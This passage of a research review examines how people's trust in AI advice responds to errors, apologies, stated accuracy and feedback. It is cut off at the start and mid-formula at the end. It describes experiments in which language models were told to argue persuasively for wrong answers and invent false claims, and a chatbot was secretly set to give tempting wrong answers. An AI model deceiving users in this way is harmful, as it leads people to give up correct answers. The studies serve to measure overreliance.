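The plain system from the first section gives 1,000 answers, of which 100 are wrong, and a user who accepts them all loses $10,000. Suppose the user later discovers 40 of the errors and claims $100 for each. A claim costs $30 in time and succeeds 80% of the time, so the average gain is $50 per claim. The user recovers $2,000 and still loses $8,000. The user of the flagging system lost only $1,750, without any compensation.

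Liability can also prevent errors by giving the company a reason to improve its system. But in this example the company pays only $3,200, for 32 successful claims, although its errors do $10,000 of harm. If removing all the errors cost $5,000, the company would save money by leaving them in. To make it face the full cost, a court would have to award $312.50 for each successful claim, more than three times the user's loss. The incentive would be much stronger if users discovered every error and could claim easily. Even then, compensation couldn't undo some harms. If the software missed a patient's cancer, for example, a payment couldn't restore the months in which treatment might have worked.

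How a company responds to liability also matters. An airline might make its chatbot quote the official policy or pass refund questions to staff, and either change would help customers avoid errors. It might instead print "check important information" under every answer. Like a "90% confident" label beside every answer, this notice wouldn't help customers tell which answers to check. If courts accepted it as a defence, customers would also lose their compensation.

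## What one wrong answer does to later trust

A customer who loses money because of a chatbot's wrong answer must also decide whether to use the chatbot again. If trust should match a system's overall accuracy, one error should change it little, because even a system that is right 95% of the time is sometimes wrong. Researchers have tested how people react by letting them watch a system make mistakes, then asking them to bet on it, rate it, or choose between it and a person.

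### Betting against the better forecaster

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reported five experiments in which people chose between a statistical model and a human forecaster. In the largest, 1,036 people predicted how US states ranked by number of departing airline passengers. They and the model used the same few facts about each state, such as its population rank and its number of major airports. Before the forecast that counted, one group watched the model make ten practice forecasts, another made ten of their own, a third did both and a fourth did neither. The first three groups learned the true rank after each practice forecast. Participants then chose whether the model's next forecast or their own would decide a bonus of up to $1.

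The model was much better. It missed by about four ranks on average and the participants by about eight, so choosing the model would have earned an average of 49 cents, against 30 cents for choosing themselves. Yet people who had watched the model were less likely to choose it. *Reproducing the original findings*, a later re-analysis of the same data, gives the counts:

| What participants saw first | Chose the model | Share |
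|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 145 of 267 | 54% |
| Their own forecasts | 157 of 261 | 60% |
| The model's forecasts | 111 of 253 | 44% |
| Both | 106 of 255 | 42% |

People who saw their own mistakes were no less willing to use their own forecasts. The pattern was similar when participants predicted how well business students had done, where the model's advantage was smaller. It also held when participants chose between the model's forecasts and another participant's, so pride in one's own judgement can't fully explain it. Across the five experiments, 83% of the people who saw both forecasters saw the model do better. In three of the four experiments that compared groups, even people who had seen the model do better chose it significantly less often than people who had not seen it perform.

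These experiments show what happens when people discover that a system is imperfect, but they do not isolate the effect of one wrong answer. The model got a state's rank exactly right only 12% of the time, so someone who watched ten forecasts typically saw about nine misses.

Participants had also expected far too much of the model. Those who had seen nothing thought, on average, that it would get 30 of the 50 ranks exactly right, when the true figure was six. Those who had watched it expected 15, which was still too high but much closer. Their lower opinion of the model was therefore more accurate, but they made a mistake when they compared it with themselves. They expected to get only nine ranks right, yet 56% of them still bet on their own forecast. Dietvorst and colleagues found that most people who were equally confident in the model and the human chose the human, so a system may have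 to look clearly better than a person before most people will rely on it.

### Later tests of algorithm aversion

Other researchers have not always found this aversion. Leffrang, Bösch and Müller (2023), in *Do People Recover from Algorithm Aversion?*, asked people to play a manager who decides how high to stack sandbags beside a river. In each of ten rounds, participants forecast the water level, saw advice and could revise their forecast. Of the 87 people in the final sample, 42 believed the advice came from an algorithm and 45 believed it came from a human expert. Both groups saw the same numbers. The first piece of advice was badly wrong, and following it cost 30% of a participant's starting money. All the later advice was good.

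Over the whole experiment, participants moved 40% of the way from their own forecast towards the algorithm's advice, and 31% of the way towards the expert's advice. The algorithm did not lose more influence than the expert right after the bad advice, and its influence grew faster in later rounds.

With so few people, Leffrang and colleagues could have missed a modest difference. Their design also favored the algorithm in two ways. Each forecast came with its average error over the previous 34 periods, so participants could see that the first mistake was unusual. They could also partly follow the advice, whereas Dietvorst's participants had to accept or reject the model's forecast.

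Antoniou (2025), in *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, had people evaluate answers to economic questions and varied what they knew about whether a human or an algorithm had written them. Participants did not systematically favour the human answers. This is consistent with the airline experiment, in which people who had not yet seen the model err leaned slightly towards it. The reaction to visible errors needs an explanation other than a general dislike of algorithms.

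### Confident errors in a betting game

Many AI systems state how confident they are, so users can judge that confidence as well as the answer. *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues, 2023) studied what happens when the confidence is misplaced. Participants saw 60 questions one at a time, each with a simulated AI's answer and its stated confidence. The questions had fictional premises, so nobody could look up the answers. Participants decided whether the AI was right, bet up to ten cents on that decision and then learned the result.

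Normally, the AI was right 70% of the time. Its confidence was 45% to 85% when it was right and 20% to 55% when it was wrong, so its confidence was a good guide. But for one group, answers 11 to 15 were all wrong, with confidence of 70% to 100%. The AI then behaved normally for the remaining 45 questions.

Participants who saw five confident errors bet five cents on average, against seven cents in a comparison group that saw none. Their judgments of whether the AI was right were correct 78% of the time, against 89% in the comparison group. When the researchers instead compared each participant's own bets before and after the errors, they estimated a drop of 1.4 cents.

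The comparison group also saw wrong answers, about 18 in 60, but its bets rose early in the game and stayed higher. Wrong answers did no visible damage to trust when the AI had expressed low confidence in them. This is good evidence that a system should signal its likely errors, because it suggests that users can tolerate a fairly inaccurate system if its warnings are dependable.

A bet in this game roughly measures how sure participants were that they could use the AI's confidence to tell right answers from wrong ones. It doesn't quite measure trust in the AI's answers, since a participant could bet ten cents that an answer was wrong.

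Dhuliawala and colleagues also varied the number of confident errors:

| Confident errors | Change in a participant's bets | Average bet up to question 40 | Average bet after question 40 | Correct judgements up to question 40 | Winnings per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 6.6¢ | 6.8¢ | 92% | 5.3¢ |
| 1 | −0.5¢ (not significant) | 6.2¢ | 6.4¢ | 87% | 4.8¢ |
| 3 | −0.8¢ | 5.9¢ | 5.9¢ | 84% | 5.0¢ |
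| 5 | −1.4¢ | 5.4¢ | 5.3¢ | 86% | 4.0¢ |
| 7 | −1.2¢ | 5.5¢ | 5.5¢ | 80% | 3.7¢ |
| 9 | −0.9¢ | 5.6¢ | 5.8¢ | 72% | 2.9¢ |

The fall in bets after a single confident error was not statistically significant (p = 0.24). One error may do a little harm or none, because the bets varied so much that a true drop of half a cent would be hard to detect. Three errors were enough for a clear drop. Beyond five errors, bets fell no further, but people's winnings did.

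Bets were also slow to recover. After question 40, people who had seen five confident errors were judging the AI correctly 90% of the time, compared with 92% in the group that had seen none. But they were still betting 1.5 cents less. They had relearned how to read the AI's confidence but did not fully act on it. The game took less than seven minutes on average, so it can't show whether this caution lasts for days or weeks.

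Users also did worse when the system gave right answers with too little confidence. Another group saw five right answers given with only 10% to 40% confidence. Their bets fell less than after confident errors, but their winnings fell almost as far, from 5.2 cents per question to 4.2, compared with 4.0 after confident errors. A developer who makes a system hedge more to protect users' trust could therefore leave them nearly as badly off as confident errors would.

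### The timing and severity of a single error

Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025), in *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, came closer to testing the effect of one wrong answer. They had 364 people watch an AI classifier label 14 images. Some played military operators looking for security risks, and others played social media moderators protecting children. The classifier made either no errors or one, and the error was always a harmless image flagged as dangerous. The error came first, last or at a random point, and it was either minor or severe. In an earlier test, 117 people had rated the severity of the errors. At the end, participants rated their trust in the classifier from 1 to 5.

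Average trust was lowest, at 2.72, when a severe error came last. It was 3.35 when a minor error came last. One participant wrote, "It 'only' made one mistake, but it was a really big one."

In the military role, trust after a severe final error was 0.85 points lower than in the matching group that saw no errors, and 0.91 points lower than after a minor final error. Both differences were statistically significant. In the social media role, trust was 0.55 points lower after a severe final error, but neither this difference nor any other comparison in that setting was significant.

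The groups were too small to establish that people forgive social media tools more readily. Each of the 16 groups had about 23 people, and the analysis found no significant overall difference between the two settings. Two social media groups that both saw no errors differed by 0.27 points, so chance alone can produce a gap half as large as the one after a severe final error.

The effect of timing is also hard to interpret. People who saw the error last rated the classifier immediately afterwards, while those who saw it first had watched 13 correct classifications since. A rating taken the next day might have shown a smaller difference. Freel and colleagues note that earlier experiments with robots had conflicting results: late failures did the most harm in some, and severe early failures did in another. They also warn that a company could exploit the effect by arranging a session to end with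 the system's best results, which would raise trust without improving accuracy.

### How far one error should lower trust

Some loss of trust is reasonable, because an error is evidence about a system's accuracy. How much trust to lose depends on how much evidence the user already had and on the kind of error.

Statisticians often describe a belief about accuracy with a Beta distribution, written Beta(a, b). Here a can stand for the number of right answers behind the belief and b for the number of wrong ones, and the expected accuracy is

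a / (a + b)

Each new answer adds one to a if it is right and to b if it is wrong. Suppose a newcomer and an experienced user both expect a system to be right 90% of the time, but the newcomer bases this on ten answers and the experienced user on 100.

| User | Belief | Expected accuracy | After one wrong answer | After one right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomer | Beta(9, 1) | 90% | 82% | 91% |
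| Experienced user | Beta(90, 10) | 90% | 89% | 90% |

The same error should lower the newcomer's trust by about eight percentage points and the experienced user's by only one. A strong reaction to an early mistake is therefore not a sign of prejudice against machines. Both users then need nine right answers in a row to get back to 90%. When a system is usually right, trust in it should fall quickly and recover slowly, though people often describe this pattern as a flaw in human psychology.

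This calculation treats all errors as alike, and some errors reveal much more than others. Imagine a law firm that is trying out a research tool. The firm thinks there is a 5% chance that the tool is unsound, in which case it will be wrong 40% of the time. If the tool is sound, it will be wrong 2% of the time. The firm therefore expects about 96% of the answers to be right. Then the tool gives a wrong answer. By Bayes' rule, the chance that it is unsound becomes

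(0.05 × 0.40) / (0.05 × 0.40 + 0.95 × 0.02) = 0.020 / 0.039 ≈ 51%

The expected accuracy of the next answer falls to

0.51 × 60% + 0.49 × 98% ≈ 79%

One error has cost 17 points, because an unsound tool is 20 times as likely as a sound one to produce it.

Even so, the firm has little reason to abandon the tool at once. Suppose, as in the first section, that an error costs $100 and a check that always finds it costs $5. Before the error, the expected loss from accepting an answer without checking it was $3.90, so checking was not worthwhile. Afterwards the expected loss is about $21.50, and the firm should check. Each right answer then makes it less likely that the tool is unsound. After six in a row, which cost $30 to check, that chance is back to about 5%, the expected loss is about $4, and the firm can stop checking.

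Some of the reactions in the experiments look sensible by this standard. One of Freel's participants distrusted the classifier because it had made a potentially deadly mistake that a person would not have made. Such a mistake may indicate that the classifier doesn't recognise something basic. In the betting game, the AI's wrong answers normally had confidence of 55% or less, so five wrong answers in a row at 70% or more were a strong sign that something had changed. Participants then had good reason to doubt the confidence figures for a while.

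Other reactions cost people money. A winning bet in that game gained as much as a losing bet lost, so anyone more likely to be right than wrong would win the most, on average, by betting the full ten cents. The group that saw five confident errors was right 78% of the time and would have won 5.6 cents per question that way, but it won only 4.0. Part of this shortfall was ordinary caution about losing money, since the comparison group also bet less than the maximum, but the confident errors made the shortfall larger.

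### Slow updating, and trust that spreads between tasks

In a three-task experiment by Biswas and colleagues, 240 participants revised their estimates of a simulated assistant's accuracy in the right direction as they saw how it performed, but at only about half the rate that Bayes' rule prescribed. A newcomer who updated at this rate would lower their estimate from 90% to about 86% after a wrong answer, whereas the calculation above gives 82%.

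The airline experiment seems to show the opposite. This finding depends on how much earlier experience we assume, because people with more experience should change their estimate less. If the newcomer's 90% were based on 21 answers instead of ten, a fall to 86% would be exactly right. Participants who had used chatbots for years may have drawn on that experience, though it is doubtful how much they could infer from it about this particular assistant.

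People also carry trust from one task to another. Biswas and colleagues found this in estimates of accuracy, and Dhuliawala's team found it in bets. In a version of the betting game with both trivia and maths questions, the AI made confident errors on only one type. Participants then bet 0.94 cents less on that type and 0.53 cents less on the other, so the drop on the unaffected type was more than half as large.

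Some of this spread is reasonable if the same model answers both kinds of question and states its confidence in the same way. Carrying distrust over to a different system is harder to justify. Biswas and colleagues describe an experiment by Richardson and colleagues in which people became less willing to use unrelated algorithms after one algorithm performed poorly. In another experiment, by Manoli and colleagues, people who saw one AI behave harmfully came to distrust AI systems in general, and they generalized in this way more about AI than about humans. A careful company could therefore lose users because of a competitor's errors, which weakens its incentive to be careful.

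### How people can overreact and still update slowly

One way to reconcile these results is to separate beliefs from choices. Suppose someone thinks a system is right 82% of the time and they are right 80% of the time. An error lowers their estimate for the system to 78%, about half the fall that Bayes' rule would give if they had seen only ten answers. The change is small, but they now think they are more accurate than the system, so they stop using it altogether. Researchers could therefore report either slow updating or abandonment after a single error, depending on whether they recorded the person's belief or their choice.

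The airline experiment partly fits this pattern. Participants who had watched the model rated their confidence in it at 3.34 out of 5, against 3.75 for those who had seen nothing, and the share who chose the model was ten percentage points lower. This modest difference in confidence can't fully explain the drop, because people who had watched the model were less likely to choose it even when they still thought it was more likely than they were to make a perfect forecast.

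The experiments also used different kinds of error. Biswas and colleagues fixed the assistant's accuracy at a level typical for each task, so an error was one more data point. The confident errors in the betting game contradicted what participants had learned about the system. People might discount ordinary errors but react strongly to one that changes their idea of what kind of system they are using.

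Attention may matter as well. Biswas and colleagues discuss models in which people take in only part of the evidence because processing it all takes effort, and others in which people give extra weight to the most recent result. An error that costs money is harder to ignore than a run of routine right answers. Someone who gave wrong answers full weight and right answers half weight would fall from 90% to 82% after one error, as the newcomer should, but would then need 18 right answers to recover instead of nine. This person would seem to overreact just after the error and then to learn slowly for a long time, much like the people in the betting game who kept making small bets.

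These explanations are compatible, and an experiment could separate them by recording the same people's beliefs and choices after both routine and revealing errors. Until someone runs one, a trust questionnaire is a risky way to predict whether users will leave after a mistake.

### Explanation, apology and correction

Han and Ko (2025), in *Trust Formation, Error Impact, and Repair in Human–AI Financial Advisory* (*Behavioral Sciences*), studied how to regain users' trust after they see an AI financial adviser make an error. They draw on research about trust between people, which separates failures of competence, such as misreading the market, from failures of integrity, such as hiding a commission. Han and Ko regard most AI errors as failures of competence, so they argue that an explanation should tell users what the system's limits are instead of offering a general acknowledgement. Kim,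 Daneshi and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows*, summarise Han and Ko's findings as showing that obvious errors could cause a sharp fall in trust, which later corrective interactions could partly repair.

The programme of ACCI (2026), a consumer research conference, describes an experiment with a very similar design. In three rounds, 294 participants built up trust in a digital financial adviser, saw it make one error and then went through a repair stage. A brief explanation reversed 79% to 92% of the initial drop in trust, satisfaction and reliance. Participants who knew more about finance recovered more.

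This is a large effect for a few sentences of text, but it is not obviously good, because an explanation does not change the system's accuracy. It leads users back to an unsound system as well as to a reliable one that made a fluke error. Han and Ko themselves note that explanations can inflate misplaced confidence.

In *Who's Sorry Now*, Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues (2025) showed 162 people conversations in which a chatbot gave the wrong time for a booking, invented a citation or suggested careers based on a gender stereotype. Participants chose between a bare "I'm sorry", an apology that explained the cause of the error, and an empathic apology that acknowledged how the error affected the user. Overall, they liked the explanatory apology most and the bare one least. After the stereotyped advice, they preferred the empathic apology, partly because an explanation that blamed the training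 data sounded like an excuse. After the invented citation, no preference was statistically clear.

Ashktorab and colleagues measured which apology people liked, not how much trust it restored. Their example of an invented citation shows why the two can differ. The chatbot explains that it makes such mistakes because it answers from patterns in its training data without verifying them, and then offers another citation. The fictional user replies that the new one sounds right and thanks it. The new citation was real, but an honest explanation of this kind ought to lower trust in the next citation, and a user who took it seriously would have looked the citation up.

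A tool's response to its own error should raise a user's trust only if a sound tool is more likely to respond that way than an unsound one. In the law firm's calculation, there was a 51% chance after the error that the tool was unsound. If sound and unsound tools apologise equally often, an apology leaves that figure at 51%, however well written it is. But if a sound tool notices and corrects half of its own errors, and an unsound tool only a tenth, a self-correction lowers the chance that the tool is unsound to about 17% and raises the expected accuracy of its next answer from 79% to about 91%.

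People seem to trust a chatbot more when it corrects its own error than when another source does. Sen and Lee (2026), in *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust*, had 120 people chat with a friendly chatbot called Drew, which at one point made a false health claim, for example that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron. Either Drew, a web page or a second chatbot, presented as an expert, later corrected the claim. All three corrections reduced belief in the claim by similar amounts. But participants rated Drew's trustworthiness at 5.59 out of 7 when Drew made the correction, compared with 4.76 when the web page did and 4.79 when the expert chatbot did.

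Sen and Lee conclude that self-correction fixed the error without damaging Drew's credibility. The experiment doesn't quite establish this, because they measured credibility only at the end and had no comparison group in which Drew was right from the start. Self-correction may have prevented a loss of trust or only reduced it. Drew's corrections were also scripted and always right, whereas a real chatbot sometimes replaces a right answer with a wrong one. If that happens often, users can infer much less from a changed answer.

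When a human adviser makes a mistake, a correction from someone else may do little to restore trust in the adviser. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, 157 people planned a course schedule with a human adviser, who sometimes failed to notice that a course was invalid. Someone always caught the mistake before the schedule was final, in some groups with the help of an AI assistant. Participants who had seen a mistake still trusted the adviser less and were less willing to use the adviser again. Correcting the mistake did not significantly increase trust in the AI assistant. An organisation that adds an AI checker may therefore get better answers without gaining trust.

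Two other approaches rely less on words. Sen and Lee cite research on robots in which no apology, promise or explanation fully restored trust after repeated failures, but evidence that the robot had improved raised trust above its original level. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey report that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts, even slightly. Allowing changes may keep people from abandoning a good algorithm, but when its forecast is already better than theirs, any change they make risks making it worse.

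All of these repairs start after the user has learned of the error, which the researchers ensured in their experiments. In ordinary use, a person may act on a wrong answer and never find out. Besides protecting its own reputation, a system that corrects itself unprompted alerts such a user to an error that would otherwise not have affected their trust.

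## Whether reliance follows accuracy when users get no feedback

If accuracy earns trust, people should rely more on a system that is right more often, but they can do this only if they can find out how often it is right. In the airline and betting experiments, the researchers made this possible by revealing the correct answers. Someone who asks a chatbot about a diet or a career move may wait years for the result, and even then may not know whether the advice caused it.

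### Advisers that were always right or always wrong

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) varied how accurate an AI adviser was and whether participants found out. In each of four experiments, participants first answered 30 two-option questions on physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, and rated their confidence in each answer. The questions were hard enough that participants typically got about half right.

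Participants then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes each, and answered again. The adviser was usually a language model told to argue for a particular answer and allowed to invent false claims. In the first four conversations, it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the group. It agreed with the participant in two of those conversations and disagreed in the other two. In the fifth, it always disagreed, and the researchers recorded whether the participant switched to its answer.

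| Experiment | Adviser | Average confidence before the fifth conversation | Feedback after each conversation | Switched: adviser always right before | Switched: right half the time | Switched: always wrong before |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | AI | 21% | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 | AI | 23% | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 | AI | 95% | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3 | AI | 95% | No | 38% | – | 48% |
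| 4 | AI | 90% | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |
| 4 | Another participant | 90% | Yes | 51% | 45% | – |

In Experiment 1, 123 students learned the correct answer after each conversation, and they followed an adviser with a good record more than one with a bad record. In Experiment 2, 128 students got no feedback, and the adviser's record made no difference. Nearly everyone switched in every group, which left little room for a good record to increase reliance. The two experiments also took place at different times.

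Experiment 3 dealt with both problems. Jones and colleagues randomly assigned 420 students to get feedback or not. About half had conversations with the model, and the rest saw only a one-line hint. Each student's last question was the one they had answered correctly with the most confidence, so the model always argued for a wrong answer. With feedback, 67% of students who had conversations followed a previously helpful model and 21% followed an unhelpful one. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%.

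The unhelpful model's 10-point lead was not statistically significant. Only 97 students had conversations without feedback, so the result is roughly compatible with anything from a 30-point advantage for the unhelpful model to a 10-point advantage for the helpful one. Even a 10-point advantage would be far smaller than the 46-point advantage the helpful model had when students got feedback.

The 67% is also a rate of overreliance, because the students gave up a right answer for a wrong one. They had learned from feedback that the model was reliable, and they accepted its false claim more often than the students who had learned nothing about it. Their decision was still reasonable, because the model had been right all four times, including twice when they had been confident and wrong.

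### Confidence, suspicion and human advisers

Some people would change their answer because they were unsure of it, without being persuaded. Jones and colleagues estimated the chance of this as (1 − c)/2, where c is a person's confidence in their first answer on a scale from 0 to 1. This gives about 40% for the last question in Experiment 1 and about 3% in Experiment 3. With the always-wrong model, 61% of people changed their answer in Experiment 1, about 21 points above chance, and 48% did so without feedback in Experiment 3, about 45 points above chance. When students were confident and knew that the model had been wrong four times, 21% changed their answer, which was not significantly above chance.

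Confidence in their own answers gave people some protection against false claims. Across the four experiments, Jones and colleagues estimated that true and false answers were about equally persuasive to people who were 50% confident in their own answer. At 90% confidence, true answers had an advantage of about 17 points. But people tend to ask chatbots about things they are unsure of. Confidence was also a poor sign of accuracy, since 45% of the answers that participants gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong.

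People also noticed more about the model's accuracy than their behaviour suggested. In the early conversations of Experiment 3, students without feedback accepted 81% of the model's true answers and 48% of its false ones when it disagreed with them. Yet those who had received only false answers were no more resistant in the fifth conversation. In Experiment 2, students rated the always-wrong model as wrong more often than the always-right one, but followed both equally. Jones and colleagues suggest that people may be confident enough to keep their own answer but not to conclude that the adviser is unreliable.

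In Experiment 4, 263 people took advice from GPT-5 or from another participant, and all got feedback. Over all five conversations, including those in which the adviser agreed with them, their final answer matched the AI's 83% of the time and the human's 65%. The gap was present in the first conversation, before either adviser had a record. When the adviser disagreed, 83% of people switched to the AI's answer and 50% to the human's. A good record made the AI much more persuasive but barely helped the human.

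These human advisers were non-experts who had taken the same quiz, and in 48% of conversations they had to argue against their own first answer. The AI's messages were also about four times as long as theirs. The comparison shows that people defer more to a fluent AI than to a stranger who may know no more than they do. It would be more surprising if they deferred more to the AI than to a doctor or an engineer.

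### What a stated accuracy figure does

Users who can't observe a system's accuracy may still have seen a figure for it. In *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019) asked 1,994 people to predict whether speed daters would want to see their dates again. For each of 40 cases, participants made a prediction, saw a model's prediction and could revise their own. Some had read that the model was 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% accurate in earlier tests, and others had no figure. All participants saw the same model predictions.

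During the first 20 cases, people who had been told the model was 90% or 95% accurate followed it more often than people who had been told a lower figure or none. A screen then showed participants their own accuracy so far and the model's, which was always 80%. After that, the figure they had originally been told explained 1.4% of the variation in how often people switched to the model's prediction, down from about 6%.

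In another experiment with 1,042 people, Yin and colleagues varied the model's accuracy on the first 20 cases between 55%, 80% and 100%. A single feedback screen then summarised the model's performance without showing which predictions had been wrong. Afterwards, everyone saw the same predictions again, and people followed the model more if it had been more accurate on those first cases.

These results support the accuracy view for users who learn how a system performs on their own cases. Before they learned this, participants relied on an accuracy figure that could mislead them. The figures in Yin and colleagues' first experiment were the real accuracies of four models they had built, measured on a test set of 500 people, but all four models were right on exactly 80% of the cases that participants saw first. A company that buys a system because of its benchmark score also relies on a figure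 that could mislead it about its own cases.

### Puzzles with a tempting wrong answer

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI system's answer with little scrutiny. Their first experiment at the Wharton School had 359 participants, of whom 238 could consult a chatbot. Participants attempted seven puzzles in which the answer that first comes to mind is wrong. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, each about half the time.

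People opened the chatbot on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed right advice 92.7% of the time and wrong advice 79.8% of the time. These figures leave out the puzzles that people solved without opening it.

The second figure also overstates how often the chatbot misled people, because many would have given the tempting answer anyway. Participants without a chatbot got 45.8% of the puzzles right. If those who opened the chatbot would have done equally well alone, about 54 in 100 of their answers would have been wrong anyway, and the wrong advice turned about 26 more from right to wrong. This fits the overall results, in which accuracy fell by 14 points, to 31.5%, on puzzles where the chatbot was set to be wrong. Where it was set to be right, accuracy rose to 71.0%.

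Access to the chatbot also raised people's average confidence from 65% to 77%, although half of its answers were wrong. People who happened to get more wrong answers were not significantly less confident.

In a later experiment with 450 people, Shaw and Nave paid one group for right answers and told them after each puzzle whether they had been right. This group rejected 42.3% of the wrong advice, compared with 20.0% in the other group, and also followed right advice slightly more often. The chatbot's errors were random, so people could not use its record to work out which answers to reject. The improvement probably came from working harder on the puzzles, since this group also did much better than the other group without AI (64% against 42%). Because the same group received both payment and feedback, the experiment can't separate their effects. Even this group got only 45.5% right when the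 chatbot was wrong, compared with 64% without it.

### Losing the option of "I don't know"

In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro studied how AI advice affects whether people decline to answer when they don't know. Across five experiments, they asked 3,132 people six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*. They chose details that rarely appear in online text, and the model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, got nearly all of the questions wrong.

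In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, while those who could ask the model declined 6%. When participants had no money at stake, access to AI cut the share of right answers from 27.5% to 9.2%, so the advice must have displaced some right answers. In the experiment that measured confidence, average confidence rose from 29.6 to 75.9 on a 100-point scale.

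Money made people more careful, but not by much. In one experiment, some participants gained ten cents for a right answer, lost ten cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining:

| | Right | Declined | Wrong | Average result per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 27% | 41% | 32% | −0.5¢ |
| AI available | 16% | 8% | 76% | −6¢ |

People could decline every question without losing anything. With money at stake, they asked for advice on 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3, and got somewhat more questions right. Marcoccia and colleagues also showed some people the advice unasked, as search engines do with AI summaries, and their willingness to decline fell sharply in the same way.

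In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025), 300 people planned events, and some were randomly chosen to receive AI advice. Those who received it became more confident in both the AI and themselves. A user's trust in a chatbot may therefore grow partly from using it, even without evidence that its answers are good.

### Doctors who received wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation despite evidence against it. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT, which about 70% of them did. One group got suggestions without errors, and the other got some suggestions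 with serious errors that the researchers had inserted.

Patel, who covered the trial in the newsletter *AI-Rx*, reports that the errors were in three of the six cases and that scores averaged 84.9% in the group without errors and 73.3% in the group with them. If the two groups did equally well on the other three cases, the errors lowered scores by about 23 points on the cases that contained them.

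Both groups had ChatGPT, so the trial doesn't show whether flawed advice left doctors worse off than no advice. A simulated study of 223 health professionals, cited in the review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, suggests that it can. Participants were less accurate with wrong AI advice than they were unaided.

Experience only partly protects users from relying on wrong answers. *Augmentation or erosion?*, another review, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. On the mammograms with wrong suggestions, the least experienced radiologists gave the correct rating only 20% of the time, down from 80%. The most experienced fell from 82% to 46%. All the radiologists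 saw the ten right suggestions first, so it is unclear how much those suggestions contributed to the later errors.

Doctors can also fail to benefit from good advice. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave half of 50 physicians access to a language model. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that the median score was 76% with access and 74% without, while the model alone scored 16 points higher than the unaided physicians. The physicians with access either rejected much of what the model could offer or asked questions that didn't elicit it. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, a model's suggestions helped less experienced physicians but not specialists, and biased suggestions removed much of the benefit.

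People in the same profession can therefore rely on AI too much or too little, and a general warning to trust it less would reduce overreliance but worsen underreliance.

### Planted errors and ordinary use

Researchers plant errors because they need to see how people react to wrong advice, and a good system would make too few mistakes to study. The resulting rates describe only what happens when an answer is wrong. How often users end up wrong overall also depends on how often the system makes mistakes.

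The first experiment by Shaw and Nave illustrates the difference. Let a be the share of the chatbot's answers that are right. If people behaved in the same way at every level of accuracy, they would get this percentage of the puzzles right:

71.0a + 31.5(1 − a)

People without the chatbot got 45.8% right, so access to it would help on average if it was right more than about 36% of the time. People got about 51% right with a chatbot that was right half the time, and would get about 69% right with one that was right 95% of the time. Most of the remaining errors would then come from too little reliance, on puzzles where people never opened the chatbot.

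People who rely heavily on a good system will usually do well, which supports the accuracy view. But experiments by Jones and colleagues suggest that, without feedback, people might rely just as heavily on a bad one, so their reliance is not evidence that the system is good.

The assumption that people behave the same way at every level of accuracy may also be wrong. Users who rarely meet an error might stop looking for errors and accept nearly all of them. Or they might find a rare error more striking and catch it more often. Marcoccia and colleagues say that nobody has tested whether people stop answering "I don't know" as often when the advice is usually right.

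Feedback looks more powerful in the experiments than it would be in ordinary use, partly because a single checked answer is enough to tell a model that is always right from one that is always wrong. Real users choose between systems that are, say, 90% and 95% accurate. The better one has a 36% chance of getting 20 out of 20 answers right, and the worse one has a 12% chance. A user who checked 20 answers and found no errors would therefore have only weak evidence, about three to one, that they had the better system.

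Other features of the experiments make people look easier to mislead. Jones and colleagues told their models to persuade, and did not pay participants for correct answers. In Experiment 3, conversations changed 42% of students' answers, while the one-line hints changed only 17%. A deployed chatbot that makes an unintended mistake may argue for it less skilfully, or abandon it when the user objects.

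The experiments also removed a clue that many users have, which is how often the system disagrees with them. For the first four conversations, the researchers chose two questions that each participant got right and two that they got wrong, so the adviser disagreed with participants half the time whether it was always right or always wrong. If someone is right on 80% of two-option questions about a subject, an always-right system would disagree with them on 20% of the questions and an always-wrong one on 80%, so they could tell the two apart without feedback. Someone who knows nothing about the subject would be right about half the time, so both systems would disagree with them about equally often.

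## Whether people check AI answers and catch the errors

Users who get no feedback can still check whether an answer is right. Researchers study checking by asking people whether they do it, looking for signs of it in chat logs and browsing records, or giving people wrong answers to see whether they catch them. The results can differ widely because people may say they check but seldom do, or check often and still miss the errors.

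*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews 18 studies of how people respond to AI output that may be wrong. Nearly all of the studies measured reliance on the output, but the reviewers classified only six as looking at whether people check it. The reviewers also distinguish between trying to check an answer and succeeding.

The share of errors that a user catches is

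k × d

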